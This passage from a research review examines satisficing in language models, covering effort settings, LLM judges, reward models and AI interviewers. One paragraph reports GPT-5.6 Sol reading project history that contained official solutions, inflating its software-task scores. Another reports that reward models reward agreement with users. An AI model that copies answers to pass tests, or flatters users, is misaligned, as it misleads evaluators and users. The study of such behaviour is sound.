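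Satisficing is compatible with this pattern, however, because people also spend more time on hard problems and can still stop too soon. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the *same* problem. If people withhold effort, many of their failures should be short. Wang reanalysed existing data on three kinds of task, using six open reasoning models. The main task consisted of 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must find a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid.

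On a given puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' reasoning was about 26% longer in failed attempts than in successful ones. A set of everyday problems in physical and social intuition gave a similar result, although the human difference was not statistically significant. On a task about relations between objects, successful attempts were longer in both groups when Wang analysed the groups separately, but the models' failed attempts were again longer in a joint analysis of the problems both groups shared. That task is weak evidence in either direction because each model made only five to eight errors.

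The human results are consistent with some people giving up. Among failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of only 16 changes to the grid, while the slowest quarter had a median of 79. The link between time and success was also strongest on the hardest puzzles. The models showed no sign of giving up. Their failed attempts were long, and compared with successful attempts of the same length, they contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually" on the visual puzzles and more repeated wording on the relational task. Repeating earlier reasoning uses computation without necessarily making progress, so a long trace doesn't show that a model worked carefully.

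The data contain only one attempt per model and problem, so the comparison is mostly between different models working on the same puzzle. It can't show that a particular model reasons longer when it fails.

Wang's models persisted on hard problems, while Qwen3-Coder quit. The difference may come from their training and the tasks. Developers typically train reasoning models on problems where only a correct final answer earns a reward, so training favors continuing. Qwen3-Coder does not reason before it acts, and its task was long and offered an easy shortcut. A general tendency to save effort would have to appear in both settings.

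Longer reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorts questions by how often a model gets them right. On questions the model nearly always or almost never solves, the length of its reasoning made little difference to accuracy. On the rest, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was close to, or a little shorter than, the average length of the model's correct attempts, and it fell when the reasoning was much shorter or much longer. Stopping early on a question the model almost never solves therefore loses little accuracy, and a short trace there is not evidence of carelessness.

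### What an effort setting changes

The effort setting in many models seems ideal for testing satisficing, provided that a low setting resembles low effort in a person. A tired respondent presumably saves the most effort on the questions that need the most work.

Hu and Wang tested the low, medium and high reasoning-effort settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six reasoning tasks. On arithmetic, average reasoning length hardly changed between low and high. The differences were larger, but still modest, on tasks that already needed long reasoning. The correlation between reasoning length and human response time was almost the same at all three settings. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit on length, while training fixes how the model divides its reasoning between easy and hard problems.

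The correlations can't settle this, because Hu and Wang calculated them from the logarithms of length and time. In this invented example, the second column shows the numbers of tokens a model uses at high effort, and the other columns show three things that "low effort" could mean.

| Question | High effort | A limit of 1,000 tokens | Half as much everywhere | Most savings on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
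| Easy | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 316 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the length L has become 10√L, so its logarithm is 1 + ½ log L. Halving every length subtracts a constant from the logarithm. Neither change affects a correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers. Satisficing would look like the last column, and it would leave Hu and Wang's correlations unchanged. It would also leave short arithmetic answers unchanged, as they found. To detect satisficing, they would need the *slope*, meaning how steeply reasoning length rises with human response time at each setting.

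There is some evidence that low effort hurts most on hard problems. In the experiment on abductive reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's overall accuracy was similar at low effort (82.5%) and high effort (86.3%). But on the third of the problems that people found hardest, accuracy was 53.8% at low effort and 69.2% at high effort, while on the easiest third high effort gave no advantage. Krosnick's formula implies this interaction, although here effort was set directly instead of through motivation.

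A fixed limit also does not fully explain the effect of lower effort. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, ran the same two models on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that lower effort mainly makes them finish sooner without being cut off. The first 64 tokens of reasoning were enough to distinguish the effort levels with 70% accuracy. A limit that only cuts off long reasoning would not affect how it begins.

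Carlon and colleagues stopped the high-effort reasoning at the point where the low- or medium-effort version had finished, and had the model answer from what it had written so far. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the ones cut short. An unfinished careful answer may therefore be worse than a complete quick one, although high effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish.

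Simply telling a model how much to reason has much less effect. Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B prompts that set limits between 512 and 16,384 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, its median reasoning length was 3,741 tokens at the tightest limit and 3,925 at the loosest. It stayed within the 512-token limit only 1.9% of the time. An instruction to be concise and give a usable answer early worked better, cutting the median from 1,083 tokens to 679 on a different set of questions.

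In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Sun and colleagues therefore describe the effort setting as closer to a fixed multiplier than to an upper limit, the opposite of Hu and Wang's conclusion. Both teams may be right about the models they tested. If the setting does multiply effort on easy and hard tasks alike, turning it down won't reproduce the selective saving of effort that satisficing theory describes.

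Switching reasoning off does not always reduce the total work a model does. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it took an average of 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 with low effort, and the version without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. Counting only reasoning tokens would have wrongly suggested that the low-effort version did more work.

High effort can encourage shortcuts. The software tasks came with a project history that sometimes contained the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the second-highest setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the share of tasks it solved at that setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Copying the answer would save a person work, but it became more common as the model did more work, including more checking of its own results. Shortcuts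 are therefore not a reliable sign of low effort in these models.

### A choice, a trained policy or a setting

Wang uses a formula from research on rational decision-making that helps to say what it would mean for a model to choose low effort. Let V be the value of the best answer available at a given moment, s the state of the work after t steps, and κ the cost of one more step. The net value of continuing is

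$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t] - \kappa$$

The first part is the improvement the agent expects from another step. If a correct answer is worth 10 units and another step should raise the chance of getting one by 2 percentage points, the expected gain is 0.2, and continuing makes sense only if κ is below 0.2. A satisficing respondent stops early because they are tired, which makes κ high, or because a better answer is worth little to them.

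For a person, κ includes time and mental strain. A model's computation costs money, including for electricity, but the user or the developer pays. The model can behave as if further reasoning were a burden only if its training or prompt leads it to. For instance, a developer might have rewarded short answers.

In many of the experiments on survey signatures, the model did not choose to make little effort. Researchers who allow only one token for an answer limit how much the model can reason, as does a user who sets reasoning effort to "low". Order effects under these conditions may show how too little computation affects answers, but they can't show that the model preferred to use less.

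When a model can control when it stops, the evidence mostly suggests that it allocates reasoning to each new problem using a policy learned in training. Hu and Wang cite a comparison between reasoning models and smaller models trained to imitate their written reasoning. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but the average correlation with human response times fell from .64 to .34. How a model is trained therefore affects which problems get the most reasoning. A learned policy would also explain why a stated token limit affected Qwen3-14B so little, and why the outcomes that Zhou and Ackerman's models preferred did not improve their writing.

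Low effort can be both a trained policy and a choice. A trained model could weigh the effort against the benefit each time, and people's habits of effort are also partly learned. It is also unclear how deliberate satisficing is in people. Evidence of a choice would be effort that varies with the value of the result when no instruction tells the model to work harder. The partial-credit experiment is the best candidate so far, but the model may have responded to a clearer description of the task. On present evidence, low effort in a language model is usually a setting or a trained policy, and there is little reason to call it a choice in Krosnick's sense.

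Survey researchers try to raise people's motivation by keeping the questionnaire short and explaining why it is worthwhile. A promise or an appeal is unlikely to help much with a language model, but plainly instructing it to be thorough, or giving it room to reason before answering, often improves its survey answers.

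## Models that answer or judge in people's place

Researchers and companies often use language models in place of people, as synthetic survey respondents or as model judges that grade an essay or pick the better of two chatbot replies. Developers also train reward models on people's choices between replies. A reward model gives each reply a single score, and the developers then train a chatbot to earn high scores. In all of these uses, people treat the model's output as evidence of human preferences. They can therefore mistake a response pattern that reflects nobody's wishes for a preference, whether or not the model was saving effort.

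### How a signature becomes a preference

Suppose a city uses a language model to simulate 1,000 residents and asks them whether it should repair roads or schools first. If the model favours the first option, roads gain support because they were listed first. If it acquiesces, a majority will agree that roads should come first, and a majority may also agree that schools should. If it rates nearly every project 4 out of 5, the city will conclude that residents don't mind which one it chooses. If the survey has no "don't know" option, the model will supply opinions for residents who have none.

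Adding more synthetic residents reduces the sampling error but not the bias, so the city only becomes more confident in a wrong number.

Some conclusions hold despite shortcut answers. If a lean towards "yes" adds ten percentage points to support for every project, one project rises from 45% to 55% and another from 30% to 40%. The first project's 15-point lead is still correct, although its majority is false. Comparisons between groups of respondents also hold if the lean is the same in each group. Claims about majorities, pass marks and close contests are much less reliable, as are claims about how much people differ, since uniform ratings hide the differences. Even the safer comparisons require a constant lean, and in many experiments the lean changed with the wording or the answer format.

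A trend over time is reliable only if the same model is used throughout. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 model judges score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Every change of version shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that upgraded its judge between two terms could therefore see scores fall even if its students' writing had not got worse.

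### Correcting for a favoured slot

Suppose people prefer system A's reply to system B's 60% of the time. A model judge has the same preferences, except that on 30% of pairs it picks whichever reply is in the first slot. If A always comes first, it wins all of these slot-driven pairs and 60% of the rest:

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.72$$

If A always comes second, it wins only 42% of comparisons (0.70 × 0.60). Researchers who put A first in half the comparisons will measure 57%, the average of the two rates. They will still identify the right winner, but A's margin over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 7. Detecting the smaller margin takes about twice as many comparisons.

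The two orders together provide enough information to estimate the bias. Let s be the share of slot-driven pairs, θ people's preference for A, and F and L the shares A wins when it comes first and last. Then

$$F = s + (1-s)\,\theta \qquad\qquad L = (1-s)\,\theta$$

Subtracting gives s = F − L = 0.30, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{L}{1 - (F - L)} = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60$$

If the judge sees every pair in both orders, this correction amounts to throwing out the pairs on which its choice changed and counting the others. It therefore assumes that people prefer A just as often on the pairs it throws out as on those it keeps. That assumption fails if the slot mainly decides the judge's choice on close pairs. If people are evenly split on the slot-driven 30%, they must prefer A on 64.3% of the other pairs for A to win 60% overall.

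| | Slot-driven pairs are typical | Slot-driven pairs are close |
|---|---|---|
| People's preference for A, all pairs | 60% | 60% |
| On slot-driven pairs | 60% | 50% |
| On other pairs | 60% | 64.3% |
| Measured with A first | 72% | 75% |
| Measured with A second | 42% | 45% |
| Measured with balanced order | 57% | 60% |
| After the correction | 60% | 64.3% |

In the second case the plain average is right, because it gives each system half of the pairs on which people are evenly split, and the correction overshoots by about four points. The judge would produce the same 75% and 45% if people preferred A on 64.3% of all pairs, so its answers can't show which case applies. Without an assumption about the pairs the judge decided by slot, the two orders establish only that people prefer A on between 45% and 75% of all pairs.

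Researchers can narrow that range with a small number of human answers if they collect them on the pairs where the judge's choice changed. With 100 such answers, the standard error for these pairs is about 5 percentage points. These pairs make up 30% of the total, so they add an error of about 1.5 points to the overall figure.

### Are the slot-driven pairs close?

They probably are in most cases, because position effects on exam questions and portfolio choices occur mostly on near ties. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, also reports that a judge's position bias is strongest when the two replies are similar in quality. This evidence favours the plain average over the correction.

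In one recent experiment, however, the similarity of two summaries seems to have had little effect on whether their order changed the verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, showing each pair in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, 24% to 53% of the pairs had a different winner when the order was reversed. These pairs were hardly more alike than the rest, with an average text similarity of 0.876 against 0.868 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

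This is weak evidence that slot-driven pairs aren't close in quality, because text similarity is a poor measure of that. Two summaries can share nearly all their words while one leaves out the main finding. The summaries in nearly every pair were also alike to begin with, since they described the same article at about the same length. Still, the result means researchers can't rely on text similarity to find the pairs that need human checking.

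Zarei and colleagues also found that the favoured slot depended on the layout of the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second slot on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A hurried person might show the same preference by comparing the article with the nearest summary and stopping there. But a model that gives more weight to nearby text would also show it, without saving any work. Whatever the cause, a correction estimated with one layout may be in the wrong direction for another.

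It may also be wrong for another judge. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also compared summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders on 794 pairs and did the same for the first slot on one pair. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 68 pairs for the second slot and 38 for the first.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, propose a correction that allows for close pairs. They give each reply a quality score and treat the first slot as a bonus b, much as Buchanan and Foster did for portfolios. The log odds that the judge picks reply i over reply j are then

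$$s_i - s_j + b \ \text{ if } i \text{ comes first} \qquad\qquad s_i - s_j - b \ \text{ if } i \text{ comes second}$$

Under this model, averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives the wrong answer. If i is better by 1 and the bonus is 2, the log odds are 3 and −1, or probabilities of 95% and 27%, which average 61%. Averaging the log odds instead gives 1, or 73%, which is the judge's preference without the bonus.

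Cai and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate the bonus without showing any pair twice. Suppose the judge sees reply A before B in one comparison, B before C in another, and C before A in a third. Adding the three log odds for the first-placed reply cancels the quality scores and leaves 3b, three times the bonus. This method needs fewer comparisons, but it assumes the bonus is the same for every pair. The result also reflects the judge's preference, which may differ from people's.

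### Judges that score with a rubric

A model that judges one text at a time may still show position bias by favouring scores in a particular place in the rubric, the list that describes what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six open models with a five-point rubric. The researchers presented the scores in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in every place. A judge without position bias would then pick the score in each place 20% of the time.

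On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the option in the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite, picking the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no position bias.

Xu and colleagues also had human ratings for the summaries and for a set of short stories, which gave 12 combinations of judge and dataset. They compared averaging over ten balanced orders with using the normal order ten times. Balancing detectably improved the correlation with the human ratings in 8 of the 12 cases, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never detectably lowered it. They conclude that balancing helps when the judge is strongly biased. This is broadly true, since GPT-OSS-20B gained the most on average and GPT-OSS-120B gained little. But Gemma 3 12B had the second-strongest bias on the stories, and balancing did not improve its agreement with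 the human ratings there.

Some of the gain may come from finer scores rather than from reduced bias. At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt ten times returns almost the same whole number each time. Ten different orders produce a mix of numbers, and their average can separate texts that would otherwise tie. For example, when the researchers sampled Qwen3.5 9B's answers at a higher temperature, its correlation with human ratings of the stories rose from .22 to .31, although its position bias did not fall.

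In practice, the exact balance matters little. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three balanced orders gave 70% of the full gain. Repeating the normal order ten times gave only 8%.

Balancing can change many decisions even when it barely changes correlations. Among four texts for the same prompt, balancing changed which one scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average bias, the top-scoring text changed on at least 21% of prompts. Many of these changes may come from breaking ties, because on a five-point scale two or more of the four texts will often share the top score.

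The order of the criteria also matters. When a judge scored coherence, fluency and other qualities in one reply, moving a criterion up or down the list changed that criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points out of 5. Researchers who rotate only the scores will miss this effect.

### Reward models

Reward models also score replies one at a time, so they can't favour a reply because it comes before or after a competing one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for a subtler bias, towards options in particular positions within a multiple-choice question. They gave five reward models questions with options A to D, together with candidate answers such as "The answer is B". They moved the correct option around the list and checked how often the correct answer earned the highest reward.

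The accuracy of all five reward models depended on the position of the correct option. On school mathematics, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 7.6 to 27.7 percentage points. On a broad knowledge exam, it was between 0.8 and 5.3 points for the four newer models. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, strongly favoured the last option, while the newer ones favoured the first over the last. Position may have mattered more in mathematics because a reward model can't write out a calculation before it scores an answer.

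These models can't put more effort into one answer than another, so satisficing can't explain the effect. But the effect could help create a signature of satisficing in other models. If a reward model scores option A higher, a chatbot trained on those scores may learn to prefer option A. Fein and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a chatbot to test it.

Their other findings suggest how post-training could produce false confidence and excessive agreement. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong one. Training a chatbot on such scores could discourage it from saying "don't know" even when that would be accurate. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time, on questions they could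 otherwise get right.

Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that encodes position and subtracting it. On mathematics, this cut the DeBERTa model's variation across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but it barely changed the variation in two of the other four models. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for agreement with users, because removing unwanted agreement also removed agreement with users who were right.

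### Ties and compressed scores

When a model judge gives several replies the same score, people may still prefer some of them to others. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied. Picking the reply GPT-5 scored highest improved on a random pick by only 21% as much as a perfect judge's picks would have.

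GPT-5's scores correlated with reference scores at .47 overall, but at .27 among replies to the same prompt. The usual check, which looks only at the overall correlation, would have missed this problem. The overall figure was higher mainly because GPT-5 recognised which prompts had drawn poor replies from every system.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare replies directly on 7,000 pairs, with ties allowed. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both improvement figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad reply. The 3,662 pairs that had tied on scores despite having different reference scores are more informative. GPT-5 now chose a winner in nearly all of them and was right 78.5% of the time. The rating format had hidden its ability to tell these replies apart.

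A satisficing person might also give two replies the same score and then distinguish them when made to compare them. Since GPT-5 can reason before it answers, the comparison may have led it to reason more. But a comparison also shows the model both replies at once, which would help it tell them apart without any extra effort. Counting the reasoning tokens under each format would help separate the two explanations.

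Comparisons don't always produce a better ranking. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparing research papers worked better than rating them mainly because the ratings were at the wrong level on the scale, not because they put the papers in the wrong order. Denney and DiGiuseppe estimate that scaling a set of texts by comparison also takes about 20 times as many requests as rating each text once.

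Scores that bunch together don't always bunch in the middle. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared model judges with human raters of essays on a five-level scale. Individual human raters used the top two levels for 25.4% of their ratings, while none of the five model judges used them for more than 9.3% of its ratings on any trait. But the model judges used the bottom level far more than people did, so they were harsh and not just reluctant to take a position. Reluctance to use the ends of a scale causes other problems, for example in medical screening, where mistakes about the most extreme cases have the most serious consequences, according to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026).

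Sunkavalli found that on Brazilian practice essays, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, although all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (.47 to .56). Correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the scores are overall, so it can't detect this difference.

Model judges also tend to give an essay's grammar, argument and other traits more similar marks than its overall quality explains. This is called a halo effect, and it is the judge's version of non-differentiation. When Sunkavalli asked for each mark in a separate request, the effect fell by half. The part that disappeared probably came from the model seeing or producing the marks together. The rest may reflect one overall impression, as with the synthetic employees in the Lithuanian audit. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the halo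 effect is larger in models than in trained human raters.

### What each remedy repairs

Most remedies change how researchers ask the question or analyse the answers, so they work regardless of what causes the bias. Only a remedy meant to increase the model's motivation depends entirely on satisficing being the cause.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | Does it depend on the model saving effort? |
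|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating options | The average advantage of a slot | Margins that are too small | No |
| Reverse-keyed items | A lean towards agreement or towards certain numbers | Slot effects and mistakes with negation | No |
| Comparisons in place of ratings | Ties and differences in harshness | Slot effects, which it may introduce | No |
| An option to abstain | Forced guesses | Preferences the model fails to detect | It helps an uncertain model but gives one that saves effort an easy way out |
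| Added reasoning | Mistakes from too little work | Fixed preferences for a slot or a word | Partly, since it also helps when one pass is too little |
| Appeals and rewards | Unwillingness to work | Everything else | Yes |
| Checks against human answers | Average gaps between model and people | Errors on individual cases | No |

**Rotating options** can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's comparisons of open-ended survey answers, GPT-6 Luna's probabilities predicted agreement with human coders less well than JEV's did. The difference disappeared when they averaged each model's probabilities over both orders of the options.

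*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test for judges that closely resembles reverse-keyed items. It reverses which end of the scale means "good" and then converts the scores back. If a judge gives a reply 4 out of 5 when 5 is best, it should give 2 when 1 is best. Averaging the original and converted scores cancels a tendency to give 4s, just as reverse-keyed items cancel a tendency to agree. The test also repeats the original version to measure how much scores vary when the scale stays the same.

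**An option to abstain** makes it easier to tell the explanations apart. Like "don't know", an answer of "equal" can be accurate if the model is uncertain, or a way to avoid work if it is satisficing. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the overall comparison of summaries, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings. Many pairs now had a winner in one order and a tie in the other. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1's disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, even though it answered "Equal" on only one of 1,200 pairs. A model that avoids work would probably have answered "Equal" more often.

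The option worked better when the judges compared the summaries on four separate criteria and wrote an assessment first. Together, the option and the written assessment cut disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. But the judges now called 51% to 67% of the comparisons equal in both orders and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would have no disagreement, and Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments that could show how many of the ties were real. Judges also differ widely in how readily they declare a tie, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of judgments about advertising in chatbot replies.

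**Added reasoning** has had mixed effects on judges' position bias. On the short stories, raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium reduced Xu and colleagues' measure of position bias from 151 to 43, but the measure rose to 58 at high effort. Across the six judges, asking for a step-by-step check reduced the strength of the position preference by about 8%, telling the judge to ignore the order reduced it by only 1%, and giving two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%. The examples show the judge what the scores mean, so their success suggests that uncertainty about the scale was a bigger problem than lack of care. However, the judges already wrote feedback before each score, which may have left less for extra reasoning to improve.

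Checks against human answers are the only remedy in the table that can show whether a consistent judge is wrong. Repetition can't show this. Sunkavalli found that averaging a judge's repeated scores made them more stable, but on most of the essay sets they were still less accurate than a second trained human rater. Adding more judges may not be enough either. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight judges agreed with people less often than one small model trained on human preferences did.

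Some biases are impossible to detect without outside information. If longer replies keep winning, the judge may favor length, or the longer replies may be better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that no number of comparisons can separate these two explanations without other information, although comparisons alone can reveal a bias toward replies in a particular position. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, an advantage that rotating the order of the summaries would not have reduced. Its share fell to 57% after they had the models rewrite the summaries to a fixed length.

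A small number of human answers can be enough. Sunkavalli removed most of the correctable error in a judge's scores with 30 to 100 human-scored essays. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%. Cai and colleagues ranked chatbots well by combining comparisons from 21 judges with human ones, even when they had fewer than 800 human comparisons, which were sometimes too few to produce a ranking on their own.

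*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that model judges often appear to match or beat people when researchers combine several human ratings into one label. If two raters prefer A and one prefers B, the combined label is A, so a judge that picks A gets full credit and the third rater counts as wrong. The combined label also leaves out that a third of the raters preferred B, which matters if the purpose was to learn what people want.

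## Models that interview people or draft their answers

When a language model interviews a person, the person may satisfice, as in Krosnick's original theory. The model can make this less likely by asking for reasons that an ordinary form doesn't collect. Satisficing can become more likely if the model wears people out with follow-up questions or suggests an answer that needs only a "yes".

### How a model-led interview works

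*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple system in which researchers write the main questions. A small language model checks whether earlier answers have covered a question, rewords the next question to fit what the respondent has said, and writes follow-up questions. Other systems give the model only broad themes and let it write the main questions too. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) reports that interviews of this second kind, which Chopra and Haaland ran in 2023, predicted what individuals did six months later. Some systems also summarise or classify each answer and ask the respondent to confirm the result.

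Either side can take a shortcut at each step.

| Step | A respondent's shortcut | A model's shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Reads only the first few words | Ignores what the respondent said earlier |
| Answer | Writes something vague, or pastes in a chatbot's reply | Accepts any reply as an answer |
| Follow-up | Repeats the first answer in other words | Asks "Can you say more?" every time |
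| Summary | Skims it | Drops whatever doesn't fit a common category |
| Confirmation | Says "yes" | Takes the "yes" as proof |

A shortcut in the last column does not have to save the model any work. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 Americans in which a chatbot decided whether to ask for more detail. It asked after at least 96% of first answers to each of four questions. A chatbot that always asked would have behaved in almost the same way, though perhaps nearly every answer did need more detail.

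### Does a chat format make people more careful?

Celino and Re Calegari (2020), in *Submitting surveys via a conversational interface*, tested the chat format without AI, using a fixed script. They asked 300 online workers 21 questions about why they take part in paid studies, with 100 people answering each version. They used a differentiation index to measure how much each person's answers varied. The index is zero for a straightliner.

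| Version | Wording | Answer options | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web form | Formal | One five-point scale | 0.65 |
| Formal chat | Formal | One five-point scale | 0.62 |
| Informal chat | Informal | Buttons, stars, sliders and others | 0.68 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The formal chat may have done worst because its page scrolled to keep the answer options at the bottom of the screen. People could click repeatedly in the same spot, while the web form made them move the mouse. Celino and Re Calegari say that an earlier chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this result. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) cites the same experiment as showing that interactivity reduces satisficing, but a formal chat seems to be an exception.

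The informal chat's higher score is harder to interpret, because both the tone and the answer options changed. Someone who would tick "agree" twice on a form might, in the chat, give four stars to one question and press the middle button on another, which raises the index without any extra thought. Putting the informal wording and mixed options on an ordinary web form would have shown whether the chat itself contributed to the higher score.

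In a separate experiment, about 81% of 200 participants preferred the chat to a form, although the chat had only seven questions and the form had 21. A few found the chat's tone patronising. Enjoying a survey may encourage people to answer carefully, but preference ratings don't measure whether they did.

### What model interviewers add

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five versions of a survey about undocumented immigrants and tariffs. One version had only closed questions, and another followed each closed question with "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The other three used an AI interviewer, told to ask at most three follow-ups, before the closed questions, after them or in place of them.

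People's answers to the AI interviewer were on average 70 words longer on immigration and 57 words longer on tariffs than answers to the fixed "why" question, which is more than double the length. People also gave on average 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. But the AI interviewer asked several questions and the fixed version asked only one, so some of the gain might come just from asking again. Comparing the AI interviewer with a version that repeated "Is there anything else?" three times would show how much.

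The AI versions took a median of up to 14.5 minutes, compared with less than seven for the closed questions alone, and everyone received $3. Satisfaction hardly changed and people wrote at length, although satisficing theory would predict more shortcuts when the work doubles and the pay stays the same. Many of their comments suggest that they enjoyed the novelty, which may wear off as such interviews become common.

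Longer answers don't always contain much that is new. When Barari and colleagues' chatbot asked for more detail, answers to the opinion questions became more specific and gave more reasons. But the words people added were no more distinctive, relative to other people's answers, than the first answers of people who got no follow-up. The interviews took six minutes instead of three, and the first follow-up raised the dropout rate by two to three percentage points.

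Guven and colleagues compared a model with human interviewers in text-chat interviews with 41 students about asking for academic help. Both kinds of interviewer used the same question guide. In about the same time, the model asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65% more text. Individual answers tended to be shorter with the model, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The study detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

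The students skipped 22 of the model's questions and none of the human interviewers'. The model asked more questions, but that doesn't explain the difference, because at the same rate students would have skipped about ten questions from human interviewers while answering 291. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had, and skipping a machine's question may feel less rude. Most of the skips could also have come from a few students.

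The clearest sign of fatigue comes from Wuttke and colleagues, who had a model interview people in Germany about migration, by voice or by text chat. Answers became shorter after about the tenth exchange in the chats, much more so than in the voice interviews. The effort of typing is a likely cause, because if later questions needed less explanation, answers should have shortened similarly in both formats. However, dropout was concentrated among people who had to use voice, and those who remained may have been unusually comfortable with it, which could make chat look worse by comparison. Participants rated the interview as more engaging than an ordinary survey, but many of those who had typed their answers wanted the ordinary survey next time.

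The burden also depends on the model. In a pretest, Wuttke and colleagues switched from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 without changing their instructions. The interviewer then went off topic and asked so many follow-ups that the interviews became far too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o.

Spoken answers averaged 609 words and typed ones 300, but people talk faster than they type, so the extra words may not reflect more thought. In *Talking Surveys* (2025), people gave an on-screen character about twice as much information as they gave a text-only agent, but their answers to the character were slightly less clear.

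### When the interview changes the answer

Austin and colleagues also checked whether the interview affected answers to the closed questions. People who talked to the AI interviewer first were more supportive of letting undocumented immigrants stay, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale. Their answers on tariffs did not shift.

Everyone who had answered the closed questions answered them again at the end of the survey. People who had discussed their first answer with the AI were 13 percentage points more likely to change it on immigration, and 8 points more likely on tariffs, than people who had only answered closed questions. For people asked the fixed "why" question, the differences were 6 and 3 points. The second answers were also slightly more extreme after the AI interview, by about 0.05 points on average.

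One explanation is that people satisficed in their first answers and the interview made them do the work they had skipped. If so, the effect should depend heavily on careless respondents, but the results were similar when people who failed an attention check were excluded. A single check misses many careless people, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. Zaller and Feldman's account also fits, since a conversation brings different considerations to mind. People may also harden a view by defending it.

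The AI also had instructions to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, and those who had the interview first were then told that they had now "thought it through", so the interview wasn't a neutral prompt to think harder. An answer given after an interview may therefore be more considered, but it isn't necessarily closer to what the person thought before.

### Saying "yes" to a suggested answer

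In another part of their experiment, Barari and colleagues had the chatbot sort people's written answers into categories and ask them whether it had chosen correctly. It might ask someone who wrote about rising prices to confirm that their main concern was inflation. Three human coders later sorted a sample of 100 answers to each question into the same categories.

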